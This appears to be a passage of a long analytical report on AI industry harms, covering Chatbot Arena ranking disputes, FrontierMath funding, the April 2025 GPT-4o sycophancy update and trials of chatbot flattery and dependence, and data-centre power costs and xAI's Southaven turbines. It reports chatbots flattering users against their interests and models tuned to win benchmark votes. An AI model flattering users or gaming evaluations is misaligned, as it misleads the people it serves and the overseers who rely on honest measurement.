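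In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused Chatbot Arena of favouring large companies. They combined records of two million contests between 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models compete in the ranking, and they disclosed this. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

Singh and colleagues' main charge was that some companies could privately test many versions of an unreleased model under false names, see how each one scored and publish only the best. They found 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from any university.

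### Picking the luckiest of ten

Testing many versions of a model raises the winner's score even if all the versions are equally good. Every score contains some luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked. Suppose that luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of scores fall within 10 points of the version's true score. A company tests ten equal versions and keeps the one with the highest score. That score will be too high unless all ten were unlucky, which has a one in 1,024 chance. On average, the winner will look about 15 points better than it is.

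| Equal versions tested | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Most of the advantage comes from the first ten. A rival with an equally good model and a single entry gets no such bonus.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, since margins of roughly 20 points imply noise with a standard deviation of about 10, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a company exploits this same noise when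 it tests many versions and keeps the best.

The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and they report its result as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Luck alone could not produce either figure on the real site. For ten equally good versions to yield a gain of 100 points, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 65, six times what the duplicate test suggests. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the true gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

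*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that takes the operator's side, adds that the simulation failed to separate luck from quality. If one of ten versions really is better, testing them and choosing that one is sensible. The note also argues that the effect of luck shrinks as new people vote. In the example above, the 15-point bonus falls to about 8 once the released model has collected as many new votes as it had before, and to 1.5 once it has collected nine times as many.

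The operator is probably right about the long run, but attention peaks in the first days after a release, when the bonus is largest. A version can also win more votes without being better at anything else. The site said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2025). Llama 4's high score therefore came from a version people could not download.

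### Unequal access to the questions

Testing more versions also gives a company more data, because it sees the questions people ask its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. LMArena objected that open models had received 40.9%, not the 8.8% the paper implied. The figures differ mostly because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

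These questions are useful for training because some of them come up again. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To see how much a company could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of Arena material. They tested each copy on 500 hard questions from the site and on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

| Arena material in training | Contests won against a Llama model | MMLU score |
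|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate more than doubled, while its general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. LMArena replied that another AI, rather than human voters, had judged these contests, so the result doesn't measure gains in the real ranking. That objection is fair, but the experiment is still good evidence that a model can learn to do well on Arena-style questions without becoming more capable in general.

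### What the site changed

LMArena said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone, and that larger companies tested more because they built more models. Yet it also promised to say explicitly that any developer could test several versions, so the rule can't have been very clear before. Willison complained that LMArena's first replies missed the main point, that companies could hide their bad scores.

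Under the April 2026 rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new people have voted. It also removes a model if the public version differs from the one it tested early. It publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had earlier counted 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing to voters and only 47 that it had officially retired. But developers may still test several versions in private, and only they see the results. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a limit of perhaps three versions at a time and publish every score.

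This correction came faster than those in the other cases. Critics published their findings in April 2025, and the operator announced changes almost at once. Cohere had a commercial reason to investigate and, as a competitor on the site, had some of the data it needed. Competition between developers helped expose a flaw in the evidence, although the argument about racing predicts that it encourages them to hide such flaws. OpenAI's economic research lacks this check because no rival can see which of its studies went unpublished.

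### Who paid for FrontierMath

A ranking is also hard to trust if readers don't know who funded it. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI acknowledged the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

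Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, but accepted that it should have pushed harder for openness. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. It then published the terms of OpenAI's access and began setting aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This would let outsiders check for memorisation, because a model that had memorised answers should do much worse on those 50 than on the rest.

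When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated. But for four months the public had only the higher figure, which came from the company that had paid for the test.

### What citation counts cannot show

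These cases involve a handful of organisations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines the field as a whole, using 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share acknowledging industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% by 2022.

Other researchers cite industry-funded papers far more often than the rest. For 2018 to 2022, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding. The study's abstract leads with a more dramatic comparison, in which 12% of industry-funded papers are highly cited, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. Those percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations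 each, and it grows more slowly than the number of papers. A larger group therefore gets a lower percentage even if its papers are just as good, whereas the median doesn't fall just because a group is larger. The publicly funded group was five times as large as the industry-funded one.

Funding type explains only about 1.8% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% that Gnewuch and Ruas state. They found a correlation of 0.133, which has to be squared to give the share of variation explained.

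The study also reports that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another. This preference is small, about two percentage points above average, and is stronger within each of the other two groups.

None of this measures bias. Researchers cite Meta's paper on PyTorch, a popular programming tool, because they use the tool. Companies also hire well-known scientists and can afford larger experiments, either of which would attract citations to honest work. A citation also counts the same whether researchers admire the paper or are refuting it. To detect bias, someone would have to compare what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about the same question, such as whether a product is safe, as medical researchers have done with drug trials.

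The data also miss much of what companies now publish. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that the decline after 2020 partly reflects a move away from conferences. OpenAI, for example, released its GPT-4 technical report on its own website. It published the April jobs study there too.

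## ChatGPT, flattery and emotional dependence

Chatbot Arena's voters reward the answers they like, and OpenAI has trained ChatGPT partly on similar votes from its own users. That training seems to have helped make an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. Milder flattery is harder to correct because people tend to like it and its effect on any one person is usually small.

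### How users' approval became a reward

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

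Much of a chatbot's manner comes from reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can reward flattery. Someone asks whether they were right to stop speaking to a sister who had criticised their business plan. A balanced answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 15% of the total, the balanced answer wins 0.76 to 0.56. If they make up 45%, the flattering answer wins 0.68 to 0.67, and training will push the model towards flattery.

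Three changes that each moved 15% of the weight would therefore look harmless when tested one at a time. OpenAI similarly explained that it had changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Together they seem to have weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

The tests before release missed the problem partly because none of them measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's models were supposed to avoid it under the Model Spec, the company's published rules for them. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was "concerning" that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company intended.

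OpenAI also tested the update with a small number of users, who liked it. This trial was very unlikely to catch the fault, because it relied heavily on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the fault. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction. The company later called this the wrong decision.

There is little direct evidence that competition caused the release. OpenAI's account mentions no rival or deadline. The Decoder reports that a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. This suggests OpenAI wanted a larger share of people's time, but it doesn't connect that ambition to the April decision.

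The commercial incentive is better documented. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people who received flattering advice rated themselves about 13% more likely to return to the same adviser. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% preferred the flattering one. Those who did mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

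The attraction may fade, however. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long trial in which people at first rated warm, friendly chatbots 11 points out of 100 more engaging than cold ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was four points. A company that judges updates by first impressions will therefore overestimate how much users want a friendly chatbot. Racing could make this mistake more common if it leaves less time for testing, though nobody has shown that it did so here.

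### What a million conversations can and can't tell us

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the shares of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The last column of the table assumes that the shares stayed the same.

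| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added together. The rows also do not show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will tell a chatbot because it is free, private and available at 3 am. Many suicidal people also call crisis lines, and their calls are not evidence that the crisis lines made them suicidal.

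Rare conditions are also hard to count. As an example with invented error rates, suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system detects 80% of them, or 320,000. Suppose it also wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the other users, which adds about 240,000. The total is 560,000, the same as in the table, but 43% of the people flagged don't show these signs, and the system has missed 80,000 people who do. OpenAI accepts that some of its flags are false and warns that its estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

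Estimating the harm requires knowing how often ChatGPT answers such people badly and what happens to them afterwards. OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide by about 65%, but it didn't give the original share. If that share fell from 10% to 3.5%, and each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply a week, 42,000 people would still get a poor reply each week. If it fell from 1% to 0.35%, the number would be 4,200. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a poor reply is also somewhat uncertain.

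### What the experiments found

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models took a user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was wrong. Readers had judged the writer wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who got a critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a related experiment with imaginary conflicts, telling people the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment.

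The comparison chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so these differences combine the effects of flattery and criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. One conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured somewhat different things, but a good part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may be due to the comparison chatbot's helpful criticism.

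Four longer randomised trials deal with repeated use:

| Trial | Participants | Length | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Three weeks | Flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Four weeks | How warm the chatbot was, the topic, and whether it remembered past chats |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Four weeks | Text or voice, and the topic |
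| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Five days | Whether and how the chatbot used personal information |

In the three-week trial, people with the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect size (d) was 0.20, which means the average person in the flattered group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group. The flattered group was also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, felt just as understood by them, and were no less humble about their own opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where a user was considering something unwise, so flattery may matter less in ordinary conversations.

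Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's warmth in small steps by directly changing its internal calculations. Warm versions made people feel better immediately after a chat. They also left people sadder when conversations ended, by about six points out of 100, and increased their wish for AI companionship by about the same amount. These effects were strongest with moderately warm models and weaker with very warm ones. After a month, warmth had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health.

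About 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more over the month while liking it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency. They calculate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The label needs care because it is based on whether each person's ratings rose or fell, not on a clinical diagnosis.

Discussing emotions with the chatbot for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics did (0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, however, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was better off. This second comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one chat or a month of chats, but it suggests that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

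A trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI shows why early results need caution. The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) reported that voice chatbots reduced loneliness compared with text, at least among light users. The revised abstract reports no significant effect from any of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people talk to it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

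*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot has more influence when it knows its user. Personalisation had some effect on how people sought advice and shared information, but repeated use was mainly what changed how close they felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory made little difference to most outcomes.

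Chatbots can also help. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness after each use across a week. This relief may be worth having even if it brings no lasting improvement, as in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

None of these trials can rule out rare, severe harm. If 0.15% of people show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a trial with 2,028 participants will include about three of them, too few to test statistically. Researchers also have an ethical duty to protect participants in crisis, so they can't just observe how a flattering chatbot affects them. The trials are much better evidence about small effects on ordinary users.

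### When each reply looks harmless

Li and colleagues argue that safety research underestimates this second kind of harm, which depends on a long history of use, because safety tests concentrate on catastrophes, identifiable incidents and single outputs. They call this problem trajectory neglect. Their example is a person who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply might be sympathetic and plausible, yet after 50 of them the person may find it hard to consider any other explanation.

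Such harm is hard to notice because no single moment stands out. It is also hard to attribute to the chatbot, since an isolated user may have turned to it because they were already isolated. To measure the harm, researchers must decide which changes count and follow people long enough to see them.

Li and colleagues hypothesize that chatbots could have a stronger cumulative influence than social media feeds. A feed mostly chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new answer to a user's latest objection. It can also infer what the user fears, remember it, and use it when the conversation moves from work to marriage. The evidence so far doesn't support the part about memory, although studies of five days or a month may be too short to show an effect.

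The April 2025 update is a poor example of trajectory neglect, because users noticed the flattery within two days and Cheng and colleagues' tests show that researchers can measure sycophancy in single replies. OpenAI hadn't made such a test part of its release process. The thesis applies better to what flattery does to people over time. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot over three weeks, even though it forgot every conversation. Their greater willingness to ask it for advice appeared early and then persisted, which is evidence of a lasting effect but not yet of a growing one.

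Longer tests are expensive and could delay useful products, and a company that looks for harmful patterns must keep records of people's most private conversations. Li and colleagues therefore want the amount of testing to depend on a product's purpose, with much more for a personal adviser than for a tool that does one isolated task.

### Four days for one fault, months for others

OpenAI corrected the obvious flattery of April 2025 in about four days, but took longer to address emotional reliance. In May 2025 the company admitted that it was studying the problem but had not yet made it part of its release tests. It announced that step in October. By then it had worked with more than 170 clinicians on how ChatGPT responds to distress, introduced parental controls, and announced plans to send some sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer.

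In May 2026 OpenAI began to address risks that build up across separate chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. This partly answers Li and colleagues, but the system covers only suicide, self-harm and violence, so daily flattery alone would not trigger it.

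The same severe cases have led to lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide sued OpenAI. By February 2026 a California court had combined several mental health cases into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said they would file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court. A trial can examine months of one person's conversations in order, which a study of averages can't do. But few people would sue over a small harm, such as a chatbot making their friends seem slightly less understanding.

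Regulators have concentrated on children and crises too. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit the effects of companion chatbots on young people. The orders request information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. A month later California enacted Senate Bill 243, which requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for suicidal users and lets people sue if a violation injures them. From July 2027 companies must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services, so outsiders will have some figures whether or not companies want to publish them.

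Lobbying may have weakened California's rules. Legislators removed the bill's clause most relevant to emotional dependence, which would have restricted reward techniques designed to encourage heavy use. Technology trade groups had also opposed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed the weaker one. He argued that the stricter bill was so broad that it might in effect ban minors from using chatbots. This objection is reasonable, and he could have reached it without being lobbied.

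### Capture, or a new problem

The veto and the missing clause are possible cases of weak capture, but they came too late to explain why OpenAI released the April update or why its tests were inadequate. The newness of the problem explains more of the delay in regulating it. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier. The three-week trial of flattery appeared in May 2026, and the best trials found small effects or none. Legislators who waited for this evidence before regulating chatbots' flattery of adults were not necessarily under anyone's influence.

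OpenAI itself has less excuse to call the problem new. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" before the release, but the company had no test for sycophancy. This looks like ordinary commercial neglect, since users liked the result and no rule required a test.

Industry influence over research is another possible cause. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences and found that only 10 of about 18,000 in 2025 dealt with harm to thinking or mental health. They suggest five reasons, including that academics follow the industry's priorities, that such harm is harder to measure, and that researchers prefer problems where they expect quick progress. The search excluded psychology journals and general journals such as *Science*, where Cheng and colleagues published,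 so it underestimates how much research exists.

Outside researchers can study chatbots more freely than social media. Ibrahim and colleagues could give a commercial model their own instructions, and Kirk and colleagues could alter a freely available one, so neither team needed a company's user data. Four OpenAI employees helped write the MIT study that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to worse outcomes, and the company allowed its publication. This counts against the idea that OpenAI hides all its bad news, but only OpenAI can see how hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT outside experiments.

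The results of the small user trial in April 2025 would be particularly informative. OpenAI says that such trials record usage patterns as well as ratings. If the flattering version made people return more often, and managers gave that as a reason to release it, the evidence linking competition for users to harm would be much stronger. The California proceeding might reveal those records, but only if the judge orders OpenAI to produce them and the cases don't settle first.

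## Data centres, electricity bills and local air pollution

A rise in an electricity bill is easier to see than the effects of a chatbot's flattery. The data centres that train and run AI models use a great deal of power, and in much of the eastern United States other customers are paying part of the cost, a few dollars at a time. Near Memphis, xAI runs its own gas turbines, and their pollution may be harming the neighbours' health.

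### How a forecast becomes a charge

PJM Interconnection operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, an area with 67 million people, according to Power Magazine. Separately from the electricity people use, PJM buys capacity, which is a promise by power plant owners that their plants will be available when demand peaks. The auctions for capacity are normally held three years in advance.

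In a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) explain how the auction sets its price. PJM calculates how much capacity it needs by adding a reserve margin to its forecast of peak demand. The price is at its maximum if the plants on offer cover 99% of that requirement or less, half the maximum if they cover 101.5%, and zero if they cover 106%. Every successful plant gets the same price. The companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses pay for the capacity and recover the cost from their customers.

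A small rise in forecast demand can therefore cost a lot. Suppose plants offer 100,000 megawatts (MW) whatever the price, the requirement is 98,000 MW, and the maximum price is $325 per MW per day. The plants cover 102% of the requirement, so the price is about $143 and the year's capacity costs $5.2 billion. If planned data centres raise the requirement to 101,000 MW, the same plants cover 99% of it and the price rises to about $324. The requirement has grown by 3%, but the total cost has more than doubled, to $11.8 billion. Customers who use no more power than before pay most of the increase.

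PJM's actual price rose from $28.92 for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, and has stayed above $320 since. The July 2026 auction, for the year beginning in June 2028, reached a temporary cap of $325, for a total of $16.4 billion. The price would have been higher without the cap, which PJM agreed with state governors and federal regulators.

### About eight dollars a month

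PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much of the cost is due to data centres. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion, or 38%. He put their share over the last four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46%.

Assuming an average of 2.5 people per household, there are 26.8 million households. If households pay 40% of capacity charges and businesses, including the data centres themselves, pay the rest, the $6.3 billion costs each household about $94 a year, or $7.80 a month. The monthly figure is $5.90 if households pay 30% of the charges and $9.80 if they pay 50%.

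These figures are probably a little high. PJM (2026) notes that $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers, because some suppliers own their plants or have already agreed a price with other plant owners. The effect also varies by place. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* reports that Maryland's consumer advocate expected monthly bills in 2026–27 to rise by $2.50 for customers of one utility and, after credits, to fall by $3.36 for customers of another. In June 2025, when the first big price rise reached bills, New Jersey's regulator said capacity prices were the main cause of increases of $23 to $28 a month.

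Much of the money pays for capacity to serve data centres that don't exist yet. In the previous auction, held in December 2025, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centres, including about $6.2 billion for ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If developers cancel some of them, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

### What else raised the price

Data centres would have cost other customers much less if power companies could have built plants quickly. Lahvis and colleagues blame the delays on slow permits, difficulty finding sites and a worldwide shortage of equipment. Only about 525 MW of the capacity PJM bought in July 2026 came from new or upgraded plants, and each old plant that closes makes the capacity shortage worse. PJM attributed an earlier shortfall to both data centres and supply-chain problems.

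The monitor's 38% is therefore an estimate of how much cheaper the auction would have been without data centres, not their share of the blame. A similar estimate for slow construction might also be large, and the two could add up to more than 100%, because the price rises so sharply only when both problems occur together. Gan's model of the AI race had the same difficulty.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM itself. They rebuilt its planning model and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm sells research on energy and data centres, which is a reason for some caution. Even if they are right, data centres could still have had a significant effect, since a mistaken model and a surge in demand can both push up the same price.

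Data centres look less important when measured against total wholesale costs. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far*, reports that these costs had risen by 46% to $56.7 billion in the year to date. The data centres' 9% share is about $5.1 billion, while the increase was about $18 billion. Even if the whole $5.1 billion was new, data centres would account for less than a third of the increase. Bowring says they have also raised energy and transmission prices, so their share of the increase depends on how much of that effect the 9% includes.

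Large users can also lower other people's bills. Suppose a network costs $1 billion a year to maintain and two million households share the cost equally, at $500 each. If a new data centre takes on the same share as 200,000 households, each household's share falls to about $455. This works if the network has spare capacity. PJM is short of capacity, so a new data centre there mostly adds to the cost of power plants, although it may still help pay for existing wires.

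### Sixty-nine turbines in Southaven

xAI chose not to wait for the grid. It has built two large data centres in Memphis, Colossus and Colossus 2, to train its chatbot Grok. It ran gas turbines without air permits at the first before the county health department approved 15 of them in July 2025. For Colossus 2, it put its turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 and now calls the business SpaceXAI.

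xAI argues that it can run the Southaven turbines without permits because they sit on trailers. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality wrote that turbines were "mobile sources" and needed no air permit if they stayed on a portable unit and were on the site for no more than 12 months. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the plaintiffs say each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long.

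The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which the state and an xAI subsidiary signed in July, lists each turbine, its pollution controls and the date by which it must stop running.

| Turbines | Number | Capacity | Pollution control | Must stop by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan 130, installed August 2025 to January 2026 | 14 | 231 MW | Catalysts | 31 December 2026 |
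| Other types, installed August to December 2025 | 13 | 345 MW | Demineralised water | August to December 2026 |
| Other types, installed March to July 2026 | 42 | 1,200 MW | Demineralised water | March to July 2027 |

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI on behalf of the site's neighbours on 14 April 2026. Its complaint counted at least 27 turbines on the site a week earlier, but according to this list there were already 37. xAI added another 32 after the lawsuit began. The company had been sending inventories to the state, but the NAACP was working from a lower count.

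In the order, the state and xAI agreed that running the turbines had not broken Mississippi's rules. The state also let 13 of the 14 Titans stay beyond 12 months because supply problems had delayed the permanent plant. xAI obtained a permit for that plant in March, and told the Memphis Flyer that it would have 41 turbines and that all the temporary ones would be gone by July 2027. Environmental groups objected that the agreement allowed another year of illegal pollution.

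In October, federal judge Debra Brown rejected the state's reading of the law, ruling that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air quality plan because they do not move themselves and are not meant to while running, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but does not find xAI liable. The state replied that it was not a party, that the ruling did not bind it and that the case could be appealed, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits*.

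### What the turbines emit, and what people breathe

The NAACP's lawyers estimate that the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, along with 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* adds that the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, about what one would expect after the plant's capacity tripled.

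These estimates of what the turbines could emit come from one side of a lawsuit. They don't show how polluted the air is half a mile away, which depends on the wind, the height of the stacks and how hard the turbines run. Particle News mentions a University of Tennessee study that linked xAI's earlier turbines to increased air pollution around Memphis. It also reports that a state official said no nearby residents would face unhealthy levels, but he said this when the state approved the permanent plant, which has much stricter limits than the temporary turbines.

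The agreed order will not settle the question, because it requires emissions tests only for the 14 Titans, which have the best controls and make up 13% of the site's capacity. It does not require xAI to test the other 55 turbines, which rely on water to cool the flame and so reduce nitrogen oxides. It also does not require anyone to measure the air at the school.

Noise is easier to establish. In *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, Gaffney describes a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle. Gaffney visited a neighbour whose children say the noise keeps them awake, and who doubts that her family could afford to move.

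### Secrecy, profit and hurry

Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before they will discuss a data centre. They have ordinary reasons, since landowners would otherwise raise their prices and rivals would learn their plans. But residents may then hear of a project only after the main decisions have been made. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centres used. The city gave up a year later, and the figures showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water.

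A nondisclosure agreement of this kind is documented influence over what the public can know, but it does not prove capture, because a council that signed one might have approved the same project in public. These agreements could also affect electricity bills. The grid operator PJM relies heavily on utilities to forecast how much power new data centres in their areas will need, and a developer may ask several utilities about the same project. If each utility has promised not to discuss the project, they may all include it in their forecasts, so that it is counted more than once.

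Utilities have a financial reason to forecast growth in demand. US regulators generally let them earn a return on what they build. If a utility spends $1 billion on power lines and half of that is shareholders' money, a 10% return on the shareholders' half is $50 million a year. In New Jersey and other states that separated power plants from local utilities, capacity payments go to the plant owners, but the utilities still profit from power lines and help write the forecast that justifies building them. This conflict of interest could lead to information capture, but the capacity figures don't show that any utility exaggerated. PJM has since hired a consulting firm to check the forecasts, and it now counts a large new user as firm demand only if the user has made a financial commitment.

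The influence is easier to trace in Southaven. The state gave MZX, an xAI subsidiary, an exemption that a federal judge considers wrong, and wrote in its order that it exercised its discretion "based on MZX's representations" that the turbines would be temporary and portable. This comes closer to meeting the two-part test for capture than anything in the fight over state AI laws, but there is no evidence here that the state would have decided differently without the company's involvement. xAI is also planning a $20 billion data centre in Southaven, and officials in a poor state may have wanted that investment badly enough to choose, without any pressure, the reading that favoured the company.

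In August the state told xAI that the company had broken water pollution rules by starting construction without permits, and said it would seek the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. xAI told investors that the total might reach $6.1 million. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At the lower figure, 500 MW would bring in about $14 million a day, so the total penalty would equal less than half a day's revenue.

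That arithmetic explains the hurry fairly well by itself. An idle data centre earns nothing even if its owner has no rivals, so the turbines are only partial evidence that racing causes harm. Rivals do add pressure, because if a lab waits years for a grid connection, its model may be obsolete before it is trained.

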